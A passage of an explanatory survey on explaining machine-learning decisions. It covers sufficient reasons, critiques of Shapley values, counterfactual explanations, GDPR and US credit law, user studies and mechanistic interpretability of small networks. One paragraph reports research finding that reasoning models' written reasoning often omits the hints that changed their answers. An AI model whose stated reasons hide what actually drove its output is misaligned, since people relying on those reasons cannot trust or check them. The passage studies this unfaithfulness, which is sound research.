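A neural additive model uses a small network for each curve, which puts it in the hard rows of the table when features are continuous. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) nevertheless find smallest sufficient reasons for such models using a verifier, a program that proves a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. They let the unfixed features vary only within a stated distance of their current values, so the guarantee covers smaller changes than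 in the lender's example.

The algorithm first examines each curve separately. It uses the verifier to check whether the curve can fall below some level, halves the range in which the lowest point must lie, and repeats this until it can rank the features by possible drop, which doesn't require finding the exact lowest points. It then searches the ranked list by halving too. It checks whether the top half of the features is a sufficient reason, then tests fewer features if it is and more if it isn't. With 24 features, this second stage takes about five queries to the whole model, whereas an exhaustive search would cover 16.8 million sets. The first stage takes longer if two features have nearly equal drops, but even then the total number of queries grows only linearly with the size of the model.

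Earlier algorithms start with all the features and drop them one at a time if the rest are still sufficient. This produces a set from which nothing more can be dropped, but it isn't always the smallest sufficient set. In the rule 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, for example, x₁ alone is sufficient at (1,1,1), but an algorithm that drops x₁ first ends with {x₂, x₃}. On breast cancer data, the new algorithm's explanations contained 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds each, compared with over 16 features and more than 630 seconds for the older approach. On home-equity credit data, the new explanations were again shorter, at 5.6 features instead of 9.5 or 15.6, but took longer, at 318 seconds instead of 250 or 146.

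The same experiments cast doubt on reading these models by eye. People usually inspect a neural additive model by plotting each curve from sampled points, but this can miss a narrow dip between two samples, which is enough to make an explanation false. When Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on the home-equity data were sufficient.

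This efficiency depends on the absence of interactions between features. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) add terms that depend on several features and prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks. The result holds even under some fixed limit on the number of features per term, but the theorem doesn't establish Σ₂ᵖ-hardness for a limit of two, the kind of term used in explainable boosting machines.

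They identify two exceptions, one of which applies when the interactions are sparse. If merging the terms that share features produces groups of only a few features each, the groups don't interact, and a program can treat each group as it would treat a single feature's curve.

The other exception uses a stricter definition of a sufficient reason, under which each term may assume different values for the same unfixed feature. Consider a model with two terms, one depending on x₁ and x₂ and the other on x₂ and x₃. Features 1 and 3 are fixed at 1. The terms have these values:

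| x₂ | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is positive either way, so {1,3} is an ordinary sufficient reason. The stricter test also covers the impossible case in which x₂ is 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, where the sum is −4, so {1,3} fails. Any set that passes is also an ordinary sufficient reason, but it may be larger than necessary. The advantage is that a program can calculate the worst case for each term separately and add the results.

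Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets, using models with terms of up to two features. With sparse interactions, their explanations were shorter on average than those of the older methods on all nine datasets and took less time to compute on seven. On German credit data, for example, they contained 31% of the features, compared with 55% or 66% for the older methods. With the stricter definition and all pairs included, their explanations were the shortest on only four datasets. On these datasets, the sparse models, which leave out most interactions, were about as accurate as those with all pairs.

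### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Sufficient reasons can also be used to judge feature scores. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. The paper shows that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones, and can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. It concludes that Shapley values will mislead people about which features matter.

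An extension of the lender's rule shows how this happens. Suppose the lender grants all small loans and applies the points rule only to large ones. Let x₄ be 1 if the applicant asks for a large loan. An applicant with a job, a clean record and savings asks for a large loan and gets it. The sufficient reasons are still {1,2} and {1,3}, since meeting the points rule guarantees a loan of either size, so x₄ is irrelevant. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values of the decision are:

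| Feature | Relevant | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | Yes | 0.349 |
| No missed payments | Yes | 0.057 |
| Savings | Yes | 0.057 |
| Large loan | No | −0.151 |

The irrelevant feature's score is more than two and a half times as large, in absolute value, as the scores of two of the relevant features. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of yes-or-no features. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) mentions a case where an irrelevant feature has the largest score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the sets of features that Shapley values average over, and argues that some of these sets should not count.

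A defender of Shapley values can reply that −0.151 is informative. Across all inputs, 69% of applicants get a loan, but only 38% of those who ask for a large one do. Asking for a large loan did count against this applicant, but their other features made up for it. The Shapley value measures such shifts in the average output, while relevance concerns what is needed to guarantee the decision, so a mismatch between them shows an error only if people take one for the other. Ranking features by absolute value also discards the negative sign, which shows that this feature worked against the decision.

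Relevance is also a flawed measure of importance, because it does not distinguish features that matter a lot from those that matter little. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1,250. If every feature is 1, the smallest sufficient reasons consist of the first feature and any 250 others, so all 1,000 features are relevant. Yet if only the first is fixed and the others are set at random, the decision stays the same with a probability above 99.9999%. Shapley values would separate the first feature from the rest.

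The argument of Huang and Marques-Silva still rules out the common practice of treating a Shapley value near zero as proof that a feature played no part in a decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common the problematic functions are. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports initial experiments in which publicly available classifiers also produced misleading rankings, and challenges defenders to identify families of models for which this can't happen. Linear classifiers as a whole are not such a family. With the rule x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 at (1,1), the first feature alone is sufficient for the decision, but the second gets a Shapley value of −1/8 if all inputs are equally likely.

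### Proofs and the people who read them

The ranking by complexity measures how much work a computer must do, which may differ greatly from how much a reader must do. The model with 1,000 features belongs to the family for which smallest sufficient reasons are easiest to find. A program would find one almost instantly, but the applicant would get a list of 251 features. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a classic estimate that people struggle with explanations of more than about nine features. An enormous number of other lists are equally short and correct, so a lender could pick a convenient one, as it could with feature scores.

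Subercaseaux and colleagues propose relaxing the guarantee to accept a set of features that preserves the decision with high probability, such as 95%. For the large model, this allows an explanation with one feature. They give an efficient algorithm for linear models, provided the user accepts a small deviation from the chosen probability. For decision trees, even finding a set close to the smallest is hard. But the relaxed guarantee depends on how likely each input is, so it requires choosing a reference distribution, which strict proofs avoid.

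Opacity in the sense of Barceló and colleagues is also a property of whole families of classifiers. For a network with three hidden units and five yes-or-no features, a program can answer every question in their table by listing the 32 possible inputs. The Σ₂ᵖ-completeness result for networks describes how the work can grow, in the worst case, as networks get larger. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only worst cases and that its results depend on the chosen questions, and they do not claim that it gives the right definition of interpretability.

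Typical cases can be much easier. For any classifier, about 18,400 random completions are enough to estimate the share of positive ones to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Exact counting is #P-complete for networks, but few applicants would care about the difference between the estimate and the exact share. Sampling cannot guarantee an explanation, however, because it can miss the one exception that makes the guarantee false. In the experiments by Refaeli and colleagues, the standard method of dropping features one at a time took more than 2,000 seconds per explanation on six of the nine datasets when the model included all pairs. These datasets are small tables, and verifiers do not yet scale to the largest networks. So the theoretical hardness has practical consequences even for models much smaller than the ones people most want explained.

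A strict proof must also cover every combination of values, including impossible ones such as the 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. If the lender's model would refuse that case, an applicant's sufficient reason may have to include extra features just to exclude it. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that ignore unrealistic inputs, which a second model detects. It shows that explaining the classifier then becomes at least as hard as explaining the detector. For example, finding a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped takes polynomial time for a decision tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1, but becomes NP-hard if a neural network detects the unrealistic images. Networks and trees can efficiently combine classification and detection in a single model of the same family, but under standard assumptions linear classifiers cannot.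 A bank that wants proofs limited to realistic applicants would therefore have to add a more complex model to its LDA, and its proofs would be only as reliable as that model's detection of unrealistic applicants.

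## Explanation as an answer to a person's question

A proof covers every combination of values for the features it leaves open, but a refused loan applicant usually has a narrower question, such as why the lender refused them but accepted a colleague, or why it refused them this year after accepting them last year. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by how well it answers a particular person's question.

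### Why this rather than that

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the main statement of this view, reviews what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have learned about how people explain things to one another. Its first finding is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened wants to know why it happened rather than some other event, often left unstated, which Miller calls the foil.

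Suppose a lender computes the score

f = 0.1 × income − 0.3 × debt − 1.5

with both amounts in thousands, and grants a loan if f is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores −1.5. The right explanation of the refusal depends on the foil:

| Question | Case for comparison | Its score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why me and not my colleague? | Income 30, debt 4 | 0.3 | Your debt is higher |
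| Why this year and not last year? | Income 46, debt 10 | 0.1 | Your income has fallen |

Both answers are true of the same decision by the same model. Someone who knows only the weights and the applicant's data couldn't give either answer, because each depends on a second case the applicant has in mind.

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, summarise his argument that the explainer only has to understand the difference between two cases, and can give a complete answer without knowing every cause of the event. The answer about the colleague, for example, needn't mention income.

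Miller's second finding is that people rarely expect the full set of causes and instead select one or two in a biased way. He also reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with them. This is a problem for classifiers, which learn from statistical patterns. "Your low income lowered your score" is a causal statement about the model that the lender can check. If the applicant then asks why low earners default more often, neither an LDA nor a network contains the answer.

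Finally, explanations are social. People fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes, so a credit analyst and an applicant may need different explanations of the same refusal.

If Miller is right, a model has no fixed degree of explainability, so models can't be ranked by it. A drawback of this theory is that people can be satisfied by an explanation that is false or leaves out the most important cause. The theory describes which explanations people accept from each other, so another method has to guarantee that the selected causes drove the decision.

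### The nearest case with the other outcome

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes explanations that are contrastive, short and checkable. In its example, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused them because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation like this gives the features to change and their new values, which ideally differ as little as possible from the old ones, whereas a contrastive reason in the formal sense only names the features.

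Finding the new values is an optimisation problem. Training a model holds the data fixed and searches for good weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the algorithm searches for an input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's data, y′ is the score they want, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the target. The algorithm solves for x′, increases λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to y′.

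Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of applicants' values from the median, and then adding up the results. A change of 5 in a feature that varies widely then counts less than the same change in one that hardly varies.

For a linear score, this distance has a simple solution. Raising the score by one point through feature k requires a change of 1/|wₖ|, at a cost of 1/(|wₖ| × MADₖ). The cheapest way to reach the threshold is therefore to change only the feature with the largest product of weight and MAD. The applicant above needs 1.5 points. If the MAD is 12 for income and 3 for debt, the change costs 1.25 through income and 1.67 through debt, so the algorithm reports an income of 45. Other measures of distance give other answers:

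| Distance | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| MAD of 12 for income and 3 for debt | 45 | 10 |
| MAD of 12 for income and 5 for debt | 30 | 5 |
| Squared distance, no scaling | 31.5 | 5.5 |

All three inputs reach the threshold exactly. The first two rows differ only in how much debt varies among the lender's other applicants, so counterfactuals, like Shapley values, depend on the reference population. Wachter and colleagues avoid squared distances because these tend to spread the change over every feature, as in the last row, and so produce longer explanations.

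A network has no such formula. The algorithm follows the slope of the score from several random starting points and may miss the nearest input. Running the network once can still confirm that 45,000 would have been enough, though a smaller change might also have been enough.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distance, the search set race to meaningless values such as 0.3, where 0 stood for white and 1 for Black. Once they allowed only 0 and 1, one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. After they scaled the features, the same student needed 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 instead of 18.3. Every counterfactual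 for a Black student also changed race to white, which exposed the model's bias. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part.

The usual objection to counterfactual explanations is that each decision has many of them and people can't act on some, such as being ten years younger. Wachter and colleagues accept this and recommend giving several different counterfactuals. They also distinguish three aims an explanation can serve: understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a better one next time. Learning that being younger or white would have changed the decision doesn't help an applicant get a better one next time, but it could be what they need to contest the current one.

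*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), raises problems that a longer list of counterfactuals doesn't solve. A person may be unable to change one feature without changing others. For example, an applicant who raises their income by changing jobs also resets their time in the job, which may lower the score again. The spread of a feature in the data is a poor guide to how hard that feature is for a particular applicant to change. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time the applicant reapplies. Finally, the lender can pick the most convenient of many true counterfactuals, as it can with feature scores.

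Counterfactual explanations are harder to give for images, because the smallest change that makes a network reclassify a photograph is usually a faint pattern of altered pixels that people can hardly see. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example and treat it as an attack on the network. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that finding an adversarial example is formally the same calculation as finding a counterfactual explanation. They argue that the two differ because an explanation changes features that mean something to people, whereas single pixels have no such meaning. Counterfactual explanations therefore depend more on meaningful features than on the type of model.

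### What the law accepts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since interpreted the regulation more generously, in case C-203/22. The case arose when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient.

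The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment of 27 February 2025. A company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Telling the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be appropriate, and this is close to a counterfactual explanation. Providing only an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

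The judgment favours no family of models, and transparent models benefit less from it than one might expect. A lender that prints its LDA formula on the refusal letter has communicated an algorithm but probably still owes the applicant an explanation. A lender that uses a neural network can meet at least part of the standard by rerunning the network on altered data. But describing a simpler model that only imitates the one in use seems hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied".

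The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only if the decision is solely automated. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The rules don't apply if the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it.

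Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further because it covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. In the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), a person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes. Article 86 doesn't mention model types, and an employer or bank might satisfy it without describing the model's inner workings.

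It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The Omnibus also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when those sections take effect, unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore argue that an applicant it refuses in October 2026 has no claim under Article 86 and must rely on the GDPR.

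American law requires a more limited explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. According to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

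For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The two can disagree. For the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10:

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt | First reason |
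|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.6 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed | 36 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Debt |

Apart from the sign, these points are the Shapley values of the linear score for the two reference populations. If the score uses two features, the lender can report both, but if it uses thirty, the choice of reference population may determine which reasons the applicant sees.

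This standard best suits LDA, scorecards and other additive models, because each factor adds its own points to the score. A neural network doesn't give each factor separate points, so the lender needs an attribution method with some rule for splitting the effect of each interaction between the factors involved. Regulation B doesn't prohibit that, and under its commentary a lender may use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes.

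### Experiments with people

None of these standards requires evidence that explanations help the people who receive them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that researchers can manipulate and measure interpretability only indirectly, by varying a model's design and presentation and then measuring what people do with it.

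"Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" reports a series of preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. All versions were functionally identical, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. The experiments measured how well participants could predict the model's output (which Zachary Lipton calls simulatability), how far their own estimates deviated from it, and whether they noticed when it was badly wrong.

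Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, as advocates of small, visible models would expect, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights caused information overload and left participants paying less attention to what was odd about an apartment.

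Differences in the task may explain why this result seems to conflict with the pneumonia case, in which experts found the false asthma rule because they could read the model. Those experts were inspecting a model in a field they knew, with no patient waiting for a decision, while the participants in the experiments were laypeople estimating one price after another. A visible model may well help an auditor but distract someone who has to use its advice. The finding therefore counts against displaying the weights during every decision and expecting users to catch the errors, but it doesn't refute Rudin's argument for readable models.

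*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of experiments on classification tasks. People performed better with explained AI advice than without AI, but the explanations were not the decisive cause of the improvement. The type of explanation made little difference, and the estimated effect varied with the studies' risk of bias.

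An earlier and broader meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. People working with AI did better than people alone. But on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI provided an explanation did not significantly affect this gap. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they do not cover recent language models.

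One possible reason is that an explanation of how a model reached its output often gives people no way to check whether the output is right. Another, closer to Miller's theory, is that most of these explanations answer a question the person didn't ask. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested the second idea in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained the difference between that choice and its own. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved later decisions made without AI more than ordinary explanations did, and did not make decisions with AI less accurate. This is good evidence that the foil matters for learning, but one experiment isn't enough to show that contrastive explanations would close the gap Vaccaro and colleagues found.

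### Reasons that language models write

A language model can answer a why-question in ordinary sentences and adapt the answer to the person asking, as Miller recommends, but the reasons it states may not be the ones that drove its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note pointing to one of the options. In cases where the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' counterfactual explanations of their own predictions. The changes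 the models proposed usually altered the prediction but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, the models typically proposed one too small to alter the prediction. A lender that uses a language model to assess applications should therefore test any reason the model gives as it would test a counterfactual for a network, by changing the application and running the model again.

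## Explanation as an account of a network's internal mechanism

Rerunning a model with altered inputs shows how its output changes, but not how its hidden units produce that output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hold that explaining a multi-layer network requires identifying the computation inside it, which input scores leave out. A network that adds two numbers and a table that lists every possible sum can give the same answer for every input. They then have the same Shapley values, sufficient reasons and counterfactuals, although they work in different ways.

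A person who knows the procedure a network follows can predict its decisions in cases that nobody has tried. This matters when there are too many possible inputs to test them all, as with fifty yes-or-no features. When someone can test every input, a critic has a strong argument that if two systems always make the same decisions, the people affected have no reason to care how each one works.

Accounts of a network's internal mechanism use the terms activation, feature direction and circuit. The activation of a hidden unit is the number it outputs for a given input, and the activations of a layer form a vector. A feature direction is a direction in the space of these vectors along which activations vary with something meaningful, such as the language of a text. "Feature" here refers to something inside the network, not to one of its inputs. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and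 connections that carries out a particular computation.

### A network that adds on a dial

The best-known worked example is a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 70 and 60, the answer is 17, because 130 is 113 + 17. The network scores all 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score, so it is a classifier with 113 classes.

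Knowing only one of the numbers gives no information about the answer. If the first is 70 and the second is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 112, all 113 answers are still equally likely. Neither input has a separate effect, and the answer depends entirely on their interaction. Consider the output that is 1 if the answer is 17 and 0 otherwise. For the inputs 70 and 60, its average is 1/113 when neither or only one number is known, and 1 when both are known. Each number therefore gets a Shapley value of 56/113, or about 0.496. Every other pair gets the same two values for its own correct answer, and so would every pair in subtraction modulo 113. Sufficient reasons are no more informative, because the only one is always both numbers together.

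The network is a one-layer transformer, the type used in language models, in which "attention heads" pass information between positions in the input. It also has an ordinary hidden layer of 512 units. By studying its weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. On a dial where each step of one is 14/113 of a full turn, the number 70 sits at 76/113 of a turn, because 14 × 70 = 980 leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by 113. The number 60 sits at 49/113. Adding the two rotations gives 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113, the same position on the dial as 17.

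In formulas, write w = 2πk/113, where k sets the size of the step (14 in this example). The network works in four stages:

1. The input layer turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
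4. It adds up the results for several values of k.

The interaction comes from the products in the second stage. The fourth stage is needed because one dial barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. A wrong answer 1/113 of a turn away scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. This network used five dials (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are 16 too high or too low, score about 2.59.

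The first evidence for this account came from comparing the formulas in the second stage with the weighted sums of hidden activations that feed the output scores. Nanda and colleagues found that the formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in those sums. But a pattern can be present in a network without affecting its output, so they also altered parts of the trained network and measured its loss, which is lower the more probability the network gives to the right answers.

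| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 hidden units with formulas for a single dial each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the output scores that belong to the five dials | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of hidden activations that carry the sines and cosines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. The improvements in the third and fourth rows are tiny in absolute terms, but they indicate that the discarded parts were not helping. The account is incomplete for 79 of the 512 units, which did not fit a single-dial formula well.

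Knowing the mechanism also made it possible to detect learning that tests of the output had missed. The network saw only 30% of the pairs in training. It soon memorised them but failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. By tracking the five dials, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation mechanism had been forming since about pass 1,400, long before accuracy on new pairs rose.

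*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) later reported the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. Multiplication modulo a prime looked harder to interpret, because networks trained on it seemed to use every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of analysis. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the analysis orders the numbers by their exponents, the network's weights look simple, and the algorithm is addition on a dial. A network can therefore look opaque because researchers analyse it in the wrong coordinates, and they have no guarantee of finding the right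 ones.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A successful intervention doesn't prove that a mechanism is the only one that fits. Suppose a network has two yes-or-no inputs and four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ − 0.5

| x₁, x₂ | Whole network | Only h₁ and h₂ | Only h₃ and h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
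| 0, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The network computes exclusive-or, and either pair of units is enough to reproduce all its decisions. The first pair detects when one input is on without the other. The second counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count if it reaches two. The two circuits are equally small, and a researcher who deletes units until the decisions change would report one algorithm or the other depending on which unit they deleted first.

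Defenders can answer that the researcher stopped too early. The whole network scores 1.5 where each circuit alone scores 0.5, so testing scores instead of decisions shows that both circuits are active. The correct account would then be that the network does the same job twice. This answer works in a small example, but in a large network with thousands of overlapping routes, the complete account might be as hard to read as the weights.

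Networks trained separately on the same task can also learn different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for modular addition, and that ordinary one-layer networks use far more frequencies than transformers do. It looks for a more abstract algorithm that such networks share. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explanation of a network will still hold after the lender retrains it.

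### The difficulty of finding small circuits

A circuit is useful as an explanation only if it is much smaller than the network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard such circuits are to find. Their analysis resembles that of sufficient reasons, but concerns which hidden units, rather than which inputs, are enough for a decision. For one input, finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's decision is NP-complete. If the circuit has to work for all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Making the network shallower does not remove the difficulty, and Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient approximation under all five standards they consider.

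They also propose an easier goal, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the decision and contains one unit known to be essential to it, though other units may be superfluous. A program can find one by deleting units one at a time until the decision changes. The units that remained just before the last deletion form the circuit, and the last unit deleted is essential to it. With 512 units, this takes at most 512 runs, provided the decision changes by the time all the units are gone, whereas there are more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible subsets. Some questions about single units are also easy to answer, such as which of them respond strongly to every example of a concept and to none of a set of other examples.

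Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A well-known algorithm deletes components one at a time as long as the network's behaviour hardly changes. This suits it to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but it can't be expected to find the smallest. Its circuits may also fail on inputs outside the test data. As with proofs about inputs, the hardness results concern the worst case, and a trained network could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. The modular-addition network isn't a counterexample, since Nanda and colleagues never claimed to have found its smallest circuit.

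### Readability scores for internal features

In larger networks a single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for directions in activation space that each represent one feature. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the original network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. It minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where x is the activation vector, x̂ is the rebuilt version and h lists how much of each direction is used. The second term, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of h to zero.

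Thousands of directions are too many to inspect by hand, so a language model examines texts in which a direction is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of cake". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the direction will be active. The direction's readability score is the accuracy of these predictions.

A high score doesn't mean the direction is useful for controlling the network. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and compared their readability with how well they worked for steering. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the output. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that in a random pair of the autoencoders, the more readable one steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.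 Among the directions that steered best, the correlation disappeared.

An explanation of a decision must cover both what activates a direction and how that direction affects the output, so it should leave out a readable direction that has no effect on the output. The readability score can't identify such directions because it measures only how well people can describe what activates them. An auditor who only wants to detect a concept arguably doesn't need to steer with it.

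The scores are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same directions while varying the collection of texts, the random selection of examples from it, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. On the smaller of two language models, the random selection alone accounted for 59% of the variation in one common score, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. For three of the four scores tested, the ten highest-scoring directions from one selection overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance.

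Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a direction for programming terms should score differently on code and on encyclopedia articles, but that can't explain the differences between two random selections from the same texts. Averages over many directions were much steadier, but these changes in individual directions weren't visible in them. Even the most stable of the four scores, which measures only whether a whole passage activates the direction, was unreliable for individual directions when the texts or the random selection changed. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether they measure readability, so better procedures would fix only the inconsistency. These problems don't affect the case for the modular-addition mechanism, which is based on formulas and interventions and uses no such scores.

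### How far the approach reaches in large models

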